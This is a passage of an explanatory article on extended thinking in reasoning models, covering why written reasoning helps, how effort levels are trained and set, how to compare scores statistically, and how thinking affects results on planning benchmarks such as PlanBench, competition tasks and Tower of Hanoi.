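# Extended thinking in reasoning models: effects on benchmark scores, saturation and cost

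## What does a thinking setting change, and how is its effect measured?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or part of a longer one. Many current models can write a long stretch of reasoning before they reply, in which they restate the problem, try an approach, check it and sometimes start again. Vendors call this thinking, extended thinking or reasoning. OpenAI popularised it with its o1 model in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, whose training recipe it published. Most flagship models now have a thinking setting, which turns the reasoning on or off or adjusts its length. The tokens in the reasoning are called thinking tokens. Vendors usually bill them as output, even when the user can't read them.

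A thinking setting does not change the model's parameters, so a tester can run one model on the same tasks under two settings and compare the scores. In this same-weights comparison, the lower setting, usually thinking off, is the baseline.

### Why written steps help

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer is a stack of layers, and one run through the stack (a forward pass) yields one token. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many calculations the model can do in sequence during a single pass. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel, but it adds no layers. To do more steps in sequence, the model has to generate a token and use it as input to the next pass.

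*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, if it must answer at once, can solve only problems that very shallow circuits can solve, a class known as AC⁰. If it can first write T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds significant power on sequential problems.

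If someone rearranges five cups on a table a hundred times, each move acts on the result of the one before. Writing down the order after every move is easy, but hearing all hundred moves and then naming the final order at once is hard. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this puzzle. Models that wrote down the running result solved inputs of every length tested, from 8 moves to 128, but fell to chance when the experimenters erased what they had written. Models that wrote nothing down did well only on short inputs, and the length at which their accuracy collapsed rose with the number of layers.

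He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open-weight models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. These drops probably overstate what a user loses by switching thinking off, because the models had learned to rely on their reasoning and because finished reasoning often states the answer outright. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which researchers instead fine-tuned a model of six billion parameters to answer the school word problems of the GSM8K benchmark without intermediate steps. Its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%.

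The proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, but benchmark tasks are finite. If a task needs few dependent steps, or mostly recall, a deep model may solve it in one pass, in which case thinking adds little. The theory gives a reason to expect gains on long chains of dependent steps, but it doesn't predict how large the gain will be on any particular benchmark.

### One request, with thinking off and on

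Planning problems are serial in this way. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The user wants a tower with A on B and B on C, built in as few moves as possible by moving one free block at a time. This takes three moves: C to the table, B onto C, and A onto B. The most tempting first move, putting B onto C, achieves half of the goal immediately but buries A under two blocks, so the shortest plan from there brings the total to five moves.

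With thinking off, the software turns the request into tokens and adds a marker that opens the model's reply. If the reply is a bare list of moves, the name of the first block comes within a token or two. The model has had only a few passes in which to find out where each opening leads. If it writes "B", that choice becomes part of the input to every later pass, and the rest of the plan has to follow from it. (The model can get around this by writing its working into the visible answer, and the off setting does not always prevent that.)

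With thinking on, the model receives the same request but starts its reply with a reasoning section. It might write there that B could go onto C straight away, but that A would then be under both, so C has to come off first. It might also go back through the three moves to check that each block was free when it moved. The model generates each sentence using the ones before it, so it can consider and reject the bad first move before writing any moves in the answer. A closing marker then ends the reasoning, and the model writes the plan. The answer is about the same length under either setting, perhaps twenty tokens, and the reasoning may add a few hundred. A large model would probably solve a three-block problem under both settings, but the difference should matter more with fifteen blocks.

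Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* gives a real example on an even smaller scale. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, Claude carries out three divisions in its thinking, with remainders 147, 21 and 0, and then answers 21. Any thinking text that Anthropic returns is a summary written by a second model, and many models return none by default. Testers therefore have to measure the amount of thinking by the token count in the usage data.

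### Switches, budgets and effort levels

The simplest control is an on/off switch. Until 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team offered a chat model, Qwen2.5, and a separate reasoning model, QwQ, so comparing the two also meant comparing two courses of training. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) introduced models with both modes in one set of weights. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (July 2026) that when thinking is off, the software starts the reply with an empty reasoning section, made up of an opening marker and a closing marker, and the model continues with the answer. Raschka thinks developers could train the same model without these markers and get similar scores.

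A thinking budget sets a number of tokens instead. Claude models up to the 4.5 generation take one, with a minimum of 1,024 tokens. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 still accept it, but Anthropic has deprecated it for them. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes the budget as a target that the model may undershoot by a wide margin, with a separate hard limit on total output. When Qwen3's reasoning reaches its budget, the software cuts it off and inserts an instruction to answer. The same 10,000-token budget can therefore restrict Qwen3 more strictly than Claude, and some of Qwen3's answers under it come from unfinished reasoning.

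Current Claude and GPT models use named effort levels. Anthropic's *Effort* lists low, medium, high, xhigh and max. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models lists the same five, plus the lower levels "minimal" and "none" on some models. An effort level influences how much a model thinks but doesn't fix the amount, which still depends on the request. Anthropic calls this adaptive thinking. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks at low effort and thinks on most requests that would benefit at high effort, but no level guarantees thinking on a given request. With a fixed budget, Claude thinks every time.

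If a benchmark contains many easy items, a model with thinking turned on may still think about only half of the items. Claude's effort setting also affects all output tokens, including the visible answer and calls to outside tools such as a search engine. Raising effort from low to high on a task with tools may therefore lead to more searches as well as more reasoning, and the effects of the two can't be separated from the score alone.

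Inkling, a recent open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, accepts any effort value from 0.0 up to but not including 1.0, rather than a set of fixed levels. Thinking Machines' *Thinking effort* lists presets, including 0.3 for low, 0.6 for medium and 0.9 for high.

### How one model learns several levels

Prompting an arbitrary model to "think harder" will not reproduce a trained effort level. Raschka describes the training in two parts. In the first, the model learns to reason, mostly through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model makes many attempts at each problem, a program such as a mathematics checker or a set of unit tests checks each final answer, and training makes the patterns in successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning itself, but its model still developed long reasoning with self-correction.

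Then the developers tie the amount of reasoning to a label in the prompt. They can do it with examples: prompts that carry a label such as "low", paired with responses of the length they want. Qwen3 learned its switch this way, from a mixture of examples with full reasoning and examples with an empty reasoning section. Or they can put a price on length during reinforcement learning. Thinking Machines has not published its formula for Inkling, but Raschka's reconstruction amounts to

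reward = score for the answer − λ(e) × number of tokens,

where e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the price of a token, high at low effort and low at high effort.

An invented example shows why this works. A model solves a type of problem 60% of the time with 1,000 tokens and 90% of the time with 6,000, and a correct answer earns 1 point. If the penalty is 0.1 points per thousand tokens, the short approach earns 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 on average and the long one earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so training favours the short approach. If the penalty is 0.01 per thousand, the short approach earns 0.59 and the long one earns 0.84, so training favours the long approach. The same weights learn both behaviours, and the label in the prompt determines which one the model uses.

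Other developers have used harsher or more elaborate schemes. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with a reward of +1 for a correct answer to a simple checkable task, 0 for an incorrect one, and −1 for any answer that exceeded its token budget. In each of three domains, it trained a specialist model for max effort with a generous budget, then tightened the budget to produce specialists for high and low effort. It then trained a single model to reproduce the behaviour of all nine specialists. DeepSeek V4 also began as separate specialists for its modes, each trained with its own length penalty. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA cut reasoning traces at random points and kept the original answers, so that the model learned to answer from incomplete reasoning when a budget runs out. OpenAI has not published its method. Its open-weight gpt-oss models take the effort level from a line in the system prompt, the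 instructions that come before the conversation, and Raschka presumes that the GPT-5 models do much the same.

The names of the levels therefore have no common scale. "High" means whatever length of thinking a developer's examples or penalties produced, and that length can change from one version to the next. Anthropic warns, for example, that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. Answering with thinking off is also a trained behaviour, so two models that reason equally well can have very different baselines, depending on how much care their developers took over direct answers.

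### What happens when the request leaves the setting out

Many people never change the setting, and many published tests use the default. OpenAI's default has switched between "medium" and "none". According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, models before GPT-5.1 defaulted to "medium", apart from GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 switched to "none". OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* also lists "none" as the default for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and suggests prompting the model to outline its steps if the task needs reasoning. GPT-5.5 returned to "medium", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists "medium" for GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Anthropic's default effort is "high" on most models and "medium" on two of the newest.

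| Models | Default when the request leaves the setting out |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | none |
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | medium |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | high effort, thinking off |
| Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.2 | high effort, adaptive thinking on |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | medium effort, adaptive thinking on |

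The third row is easy to get wrong because those Claude models have separate controls for effort and thinking. A request that sets neither runs at high effort with no thinking. Defaults also differ between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. A tester who sends both models the same request without a thinking setting is comparing a model that does not think with one that does, and may attribute to the newer model a gain that came from the setting. Thinking cannot be turned off on some of the newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

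### Counting successes

The basic measure is the success rate, the share of tasks that the model solves. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. Careful testers therefore average over several attempts.

Some studies report pass@k instead, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.3 and k = 5, that is 0.83. In practice, testers estimate pass@k by making n ≥ k attempts, counting the c correct ones, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Thinking can raise the success rate by a much larger factor than it raises pass@k. For example, if thinking triples the success rate on a task from 0.3 to 0.9, pass@5 rises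 only from 0.83 to nearly 1. Pass@k also counts a task as solved when only one attempt is right, but a user can benefit from that attempt only if they have some way to tell it from the wrong ones.

Two success rates on the same tasks leave out something useful, namely which tasks changed. A gained task is one that the model fails at the lower setting and solves at the higher one, and a lost task is the reverse. Take a benchmark of 200 problems, of which a model solves 150 with thinking off and 160 with thinking on:

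| | Solved with thinking on | Failed with thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Solved with thinking off | 140 | 10 lost |
| Failed with thinking off | 20 gained | 30 |

The success rate rises from 75% to 80%. We can test whether chance could explain the rise with the exact McNemar test, which excludes the 170 problems on which the two settings agree and uses only the 30 on which they differ. If thinking made no difference, each of these 30 would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the probability of 20 or more gains would be 0.049. Doubling this to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.10. A setting with no effect would therefore produce a split this uneven about one time in ten, so the five-point rise may be chance. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from just below zero to about ten points.

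The same five-point gain could be much stronger evidence. With 10 problems gained and none lost, p is 0.002. With twice as many problems and the same proportions (40 gained and 20 lost out of 400), p is about 0.01. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a paper reports only 75% and 80%. With only those percentages, they have to treat the two runs as separate samples of 200, which gives a p-value of about 0.23.

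When a model solves a problem in the baseline run but fails it with extended thinking, the failure may be due to chance. Suppose a benchmark has 200 problems, and the model solves 40 of them half the time under either setting. Two runs with identical settings would disagree on about 20 of those 40, with about ten gains and ten losses. Running the baseline twice shows how many results change by chance. To find out whether thinking made the model more likely to fail a particular problem, a tester has to repeat that problem many times at both settings.

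## How much does thinking raise success on planning tasks?

A planning task consists of a start state, a set of actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which change the state. In a delivery task, a truck and a package might start in Paris, and the goal might be to have the package in London. The truck can drive only between connected cities, and driving changes its location. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start state to a state that meets the goal. In this example, the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

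Researchers usually write these tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which defines every action exactly, so a program can check a plan without a reference answer. The standard checker, VAL, carries out the actions in order, rejects the whole plan if a single precondition fails, and then tests whether the goal holds. Most tests accept any valid plan, even if a shorter one exists.

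Reasoning models can also be compared on planning tasks with non-AI programs called classical planners, which have worked successfully for decades by searching through possible sequences of actions. Their results don't depend on what the actions and objects are called.

The block-stacking problem in the previous section comes from Blocksworld, the domain researchers have used most in tests of language models. Blocksworld is so common in textbooks and on the web that a model might solve small tasks by recalling similar ones. Mystery Blocksworld guards against this by keeping the rules but changing the words, so that picking up a block becomes "attack" and stacking it becomes "overcome". A stricter version uses random strings instead. Because the underlying problem is the same, a drop in a model's score comes from the change of wording.

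### o1 on PlanBench

Asking earlier models to write out their reasoning did little to improve their planning. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (2024) reports that worked examples of step-by-step reasoning for Blocksworld stopped helping GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus once a task had more than a handful of blocks.

OpenAI's o1-preview did much better. Within a week of its release, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it on PlanBench, a benchmark they had been running on new models since 2022 (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, 2024). The main test set has 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks, which take 2 to 16 steps to solve, and a disguised copy of each task.

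| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| o1-mini | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the best ordinary model | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |

With random strings for names, o1-preview still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had solved none.

The size of the gain depends on the baseline. On ordinary Blocksworld, o1-preview scored 35 points higher than Llama 3.1 405B and 62 points higher than GPT-4o, which Valmeekam and colleagues guessed was its underlying model. Neither figure isolates the effect of thinking, because OpenAI had also trained o1 differently. The smaller reasoning model o1-mini solved fewer of the ordinary tasks than Llama, so reasoning before answering did not guarantee a better score.

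The success did not extend far beyond the test set. On 110 larger tasks, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%, and most of the tasks it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Valmeekam and colleagues also altered 100 small tasks so that no plan could reach the goal. The model identified 27 of them as unsolvable and wrote a full plan for 54. It also labelled 11.5% of solvable tasks impossible when they used random names. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 tasks in the main set in about a quarter of a second each, while o1-preview took 40 seconds on average.

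### Competition tasks

A year later, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, 360 in all, to reduce the risk that a model had seen them in training. Besides Blocksworld, the domains include running an elevator, making sandwiches for children with allergies, coordinating planetary rovers and solving Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The Blocksworld tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans exceed 1,000 steps.

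Each language model had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, including two winners from the 2023 competition, with limits of 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. They also ran the language models again after replacing every name in every task with a random string.

| Model or planner | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
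|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the best planner is small enough to be chance. The two have very different strengths. Gemini solved 44 of the sandwich tasks to the planner's 23, but only 16 of the rover tasks to its 31. The differences by domain imply that Gemini solved at least 45 tasks the planner missed, and the planner solved at least 34 that Gemini missed. A McNemar test on these counts gives a p-value of about 0.26 or more. Even a tie with a competition-winning planner is a large change from 2024, when the best reasoning model failed most Blocksworld tasks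 with more than five blocks.

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were disguised, and it used many more thinking tokens on those versions, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. It may have needed the extra tokens to work out relations that are obvious from the normal names. Its reasoning shows that it consistently recognised the familiar domain under the random names in Blocksworld, Sokoban and two other domains, and never in the remaining four. The net loss was seven tasks in each group of four, so recognising the domain doesn't appear to have raised the score.

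GPT-5 solved 205 of the 360 tasks, while GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released four months earlier, solved 20, but thinking may not explain the whole gap. Corrêa and colleagues attribute it to GPT-5's training for problems that require reasoning. That is plausible, but the models have different weights, and OpenAI may have changed the training data, the size and much else. The prompt also told every model to provide only the plan. GPT-5, at its default medium effort, could still reason privately before answering, whereas GPT-4.1 had to answer without any working if it followed the instruction. Isolating the effect of thinking would require running GPT-5 on the same tasks at its lowest effort level and again at a higher one.

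### The same model with thinking off and on

Few researchers have tested the same model weights with thinking on and off on planning tasks. A search for such studies from 2025 and 2026 found six, though there may be others. Three test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with a thinking switch. The others test small open-weight models, Claude 4 Opus, and models from Google and OpenAI. None tests a DeepSeek model with thinking on and off. The DeepSeek comparisons in this literature are between V3 or V3.1 and R1, which was trained differently.

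*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) has the simplest of the six comparisons. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 93 tasks from five older competition domains. The model solved 54 tasks (58.1%) with thinking off and 59 (63.4%) with thinking on, while its average planning time rose from 29 to 113 seconds. The paper doesn't report how many tasks were solved only with thinking on or only with it off, but a net gain of five can't be strong evidence. Even if thinking gained five tasks and lost none, the McNemar p-value would be 0.06, and any losses would raise it.

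In this study's baseline, Claude wrote a good deal of reasoning in its answer even with thinking off, because the prompt asked for an overview of the strategy, then a reason for each action and a statement confirming that the reason was sound. The gain from thinking was therefore probably smaller than it would have been if the baseline answers had only listed actions.

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain. Most items in its benchmark, ACPBench-Hard, are questions about a planning task rather than requests for a whole plan. Some concern a single step or a given plan: which actions are possible now, what changes if a certain action happens, or where a proposed plan first breaks a rule. Others, such as naming an action that can never become possible, require considering everything that could ever happen. The team tested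 eleven open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families. On 800 questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 47.8% with thinking off and 62.0% with thinking on, a gain of 114 correct answers, which is far too large to be due to chance.

The two conditions also differed in their prompts and randomness settings. The examples in the prompt showed only answers in one condition and full reasoning in the other, and the randomness settings followed each developer's separate recommendations for the two modes. The 14-point difference is therefore the combined effect of thinking, the examples and the settings. Users who follow the developers' advice would change the randomness settings too, but most don't supply worked examples.

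The gain was uneven across the types of question. Huang and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which each answer depends on two abilities, one for following individual steps and one for surveying what is reachable. The probability of a correct answer is the product

P(correct) = σ(θ₁ − b₁) × σ(θ₂ − b₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, b₁ and b₂ are the question's difficulties, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. Across all the models, thinking went with an increase of 1.81 in the step-following ability and a decrease of 0.39 in the surveying ability.

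An increase of 1.81 would raise the first factor, step-following, from 50% to about 86%. How much this raises the chance of a correct answer on a given question depends on the second factor. If the second factor is 90%, the chance rises from 45% to 77%, but if it is 10%, the chance rises from 5% to less than 9%.

The evidence that thinking does nothing for surveying is weaker than the evidence that it helps with steps. On the hardest question type, naming an impossible action, Qwen3.5-27B got only 7% right even with thinking on. Nearly every model scored close to zero in every condition, so a modest improvement in the underlying ability would hardly show. A separate experiment does give some support to the idea that thinking doesn't help with surveying. Given a complete list of the facts that could ever become true, Qwen3.5-27B improved from 55% to 70% on questions about reachable facts.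 A partial list lowered its score to 37%. The model could use a complete survey, but its own reasoning apparently did not produce one reliably.

### When a robot is waiting

The two studies of robots give less encouraging results for thinking. *A Systematic Study of Large Language Models for Task and Motion Planning* (Mendez-Mendez, 2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini inside planning systems for simulated robots. The robots had to pack boxes into a small area, for example, or collect rock samples and send the results to a lander. The language model proposed part of the solution, such as the order of actions or the positions of objects. An engineered program then checked the proposal and returned any errors, and the model tried again. The whole system had 300 seconds.

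Thinking was clearly ahead in only 3 of 132 comparisons, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the packing tasks. In the other 129, the version that answered directly either did better or showed no clear difference in a test on 50 paired trials, corrected for the large number of comparisons. The test may have missed small effects in either direction in many of these comparisons, and in the rover domains all the language-model systems solved so few tasks that there was little to compare.

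The time limit and the checker explain much of this. Suppose a direct attempt takes 10 seconds and works 20% of the time, while an attempt with thinking takes 100 seconds and works 70% of the time. In 300 seconds, the direct version gets 30 attempts and the thinking version gets three. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8³⁰, or 99.9%, for the direct version and 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, for the thinking version. A user who needs one good plan and has no checker would still prefer the thinking version. Mendez-Mendez therefore shows that thinking can be a poor use of limited time when something else can verify the plan, not that it makes the plans worse.

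*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) tests Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus as controllers of simulated agents that see their surroundings. With thinking on, planning and perception scores rose, especially on long-term planning tasks. Success fell on tasks that depend on precise movement, such as alignment and navigation. The researchers suggest that long reasoning interfered with simple actions, though they did not isolate the cause. A benchmark that averages planning and movement scores could therefore show no effect even if thinking changed both.

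### Puzzles of rising size

Apple researchers made the best-known comparison of this kind in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, on four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time:

- Tower of Hanoi has a stack of disks on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023.
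- Checker Jumping has red and blue checkers in a row with one gap. They must swap sides by sliding or jumping forward, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves with n checkers of each colour.
- River Crossing has pairs of people, each an actor and an agent, who must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World is the familiar stacking problem.

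The models had up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The researchers collected 25 answers per model at each size and checked every move with a simulator.

They found three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well as the versions with it, or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, thinking was ahead and the gap widened with size. On the largest, both versions fell to zero, although thinking delayed the fall. The same pattern appeared in plain accuracy and in a comparison of pass@k with equal token budgets, in which the version without thinking could spend its savings on extra attempts. (Equal budgets answer a different question from a simple on/off test.)

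Thinking gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a large gain on medium-sized puzzles and around none on the smallest and largest. On this evidence, one number can't describe how much thinking helps with planning, because the average gain depends on how many puzzles of each size the tester includes. The evidence that thinking does harm on small puzzles is weaker. With 25 answers, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

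Shojaee and colleagues also found that, near the point of collapse, the reasoning models began to use fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles grew, even though most were well below their token limit. The drop was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and milder in Claude. When the prompt included a correct procedure for solving Tower of Hanoi, the models failed at about the same puzzle size as they did without it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a basic limit in carrying out exact steps.

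### What the critics got right

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the first widely read reply, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. The most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models as failing for not solving an impossible puzzle. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same objection. The objection was correct, and in a revised version of *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple team limited the puzzle to fewer than six pairs. This left most of the collapse in place, because the models' scores had mostly collapsed already at three pairs, where the puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

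Lawsen's argument about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 disks, and the Apple team dropped all sizes above 12. The collapse came at about eight disks, where listing all 255 moves takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this in a later version and argues instead that the models stopped early by choice. Some outputs did break off with a remark that the pattern continues and that the list would be too long. But stopping early can't explain most of the failures, because the answers contained illegal moves. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40.

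A model's score on whole puzzles in this test can collapse without a sudden loss of ability at some size, because even a small, steady error rate compounds over many moves. If each move is correct with probability p, a sequence of m moves is entirely correct with probability pᵐ. At p = 0.99, this gives 73% for 5 disks, 28% for 7, 8% for 8 and practically zero for 10. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) makes this argument with a more accurate model. At 99.99% per move, it would still fail 13 disks more than half the time.

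The Apple data only partly fit this account. With eight disks the first error came at around move 40, and with about ten disks it usually came within the first 100 moves, which is roughly what an error rate of 1% to 3% per move would produce. But Claude solved five disks almost perfectly, which implies a lower error rate on short puzzles, and it failed before move 50 with 12 disks even though it had passed move 100 with 10. Solution length also doesn't explain why it failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. The Apple team suspects that models have seen few examples of that puzzle. The team also reran DeepSeek-R1 without random sampling, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky sampling as the main cause but not accumulating errors, since a model can make mistakes without randomness.

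*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure. The small model Qwen3-4B, without thinking, began a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly and made 22 legal moves. It then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3 and continued with illegal moves. Its answer ended after 63 moves with a claim that the puzzle was solved, although the shortest solution takes 127.

The last objection is that the models should have had tools. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were correct and used under 5,000 tokens, though the number of trials was small. Khan and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini on River Crossing. Without tools, it failed at five pairs and sometimes answered that solvable versions were impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved 20 pairs with a boat for four, after a simulation it ran showed a mistake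 in its first strategy. GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering, also had Python and solved up to five pairs, but at 20 pairs it produced an invalid plan and did not detect the error. This comparison rests on a handful of conversations with two different models, so it is at most a hint that thinking still matters once a model has tools.

The Apple team replied that its aim was to test reasoning and that a program for these puzzles is probably in the training data. This is partly fair, because listing 255 moves without a mistake takes more sustained care than recalling the few lines of the standard Tower of Hanoi program. But most people with a large planning problem would let the model write code, so the collapse in accuracy when it lists the moves itself matters little to them.

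Later results are mixed on whether the limits were fundamental. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) tested only Tower of Hanoi, where every size has a solution, with at most eight disks. Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1 again reached their limit at roughly seven or eight disks. On Blocksworld, newer models solve much larger problems than those on which the 2024 and early 2025 models failed. Gemini 3 Pro solved 35 of the 45 large Blocksworld tasks in the competition study, six more than the best classical planner. The point of collapse evidently depends on the model and the puzzle, so a limit measured on Claude 3.7 Sonnet is little help in predicting where a 2026 model will fail.

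### Longer plans and shorter plans

A valid plan may still be longer than necessary. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) examined whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest plan in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*. They built Blocksworld tasks for which they could directly calculate the minimum number of actions. Each block on top of a needed block takes two actions to clear away, one to lift it and one to put it down. Each needed block except the bottom one takes two more to put in place. If a task requires block A on block B, with seven blocks on top of A and three on top of B, the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

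Gemini 3 Pro found the shortest possible plans for some tasks with more than 100 goal blocks. LAMA, the classical planner in the comparison, failed or gave longer plans than necessary beyond about 25 goal blocks. Gemini still found shortest plans when the tasks were rewritten as abstract operations on a graph, with no mention of blocks, but it began to fail intermittently at around 90 goal blocks and failed consistently after 150.

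Gemini was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. In the main series with many goal blocks, it solved about 58% of the tasks but found the shortest plan in only 21%. When each tower contained two goal blocks, so that Gemini could no longer treat the towers separately, it solved about the same share but found the shortest plan in only 10%. The comparison with classical planners also depends on the test conditions. The planner that guarantees shortest plans had 60 seconds per task and solved none.

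Gemini used about 47 thinking tokens for each step of the shortest plan, and this ratio stayed nearly constant as plans grew longer. At that rate, the 22-step plan would take about 1,000 tokens. The theory in the previous section predicts a steady ratio if the model works through the plan one step at a time. Failures clustered at the highest token counts, which suggests that the model ran out of room for the procedure. o3-mini, in contrast, had cut its reasoning short as the puzzles became too hard. Bohnet and colleagues did not run the model with thinking off, so their results show how it uses its thinking tokens but not how many more tasks it would fail without them.

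Sokoban remains difficult for reasoning models. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable many moves before the mistake shows. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) simplified the puzzle so that difficulty came mainly from the length of the solution. Reasoning models still got steadily worse when a solution required more than 25 moves, and access to planning software helped only modestly. In the competition study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban tasks, compared with 22 for the best classical planner, but it solved all 45 tasks in a domain about collecting spanners. Plan length can't be the whole explanation, since Gemini handles Blocksworld plans of far more than 25 steps. A Blocksworld solver can always recover from a mistake by putting the blocks on the table and starting again, which isn't possible after a wrong push in Sokoban has made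 the puzzle unsolvable.

Planning from images is even harder for most models. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on interactive tasks such as rotating pipes until they all connect, trapping a moving cat or untangling ropes. The model sees a picture, chooses an action and receives a new picture. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 49.8% of the planning episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol 19.8% and GPT-5.5 8.0%, and no other model exceeded 6%. All 13 did better at answering questions about such scenes than at acting in them. The main results compare different models rather than thinking settings, so the rise from 8.0% to 49.8% has the same ambiguity as the jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. But GPT-6 Astra's score is far from both zero and the ceiling, so these tasks would be good for comparing thinking settings on the same weights.

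## On which other tasks does thinking help, and where does it do harm?

In the planning studies, thinking helped most when a task needed many dependent steps, but not so many that the model lost track of them. Thinking also produces large gains in competition mathematics and programming, which need many dependent steps too. The gains are small on questions that mostly test knowledge, and scores fall on a few kinds of task.

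### Mathematics, code and science

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025) lists scores for the same model weights with thinking off and on across a wide range of tasks.

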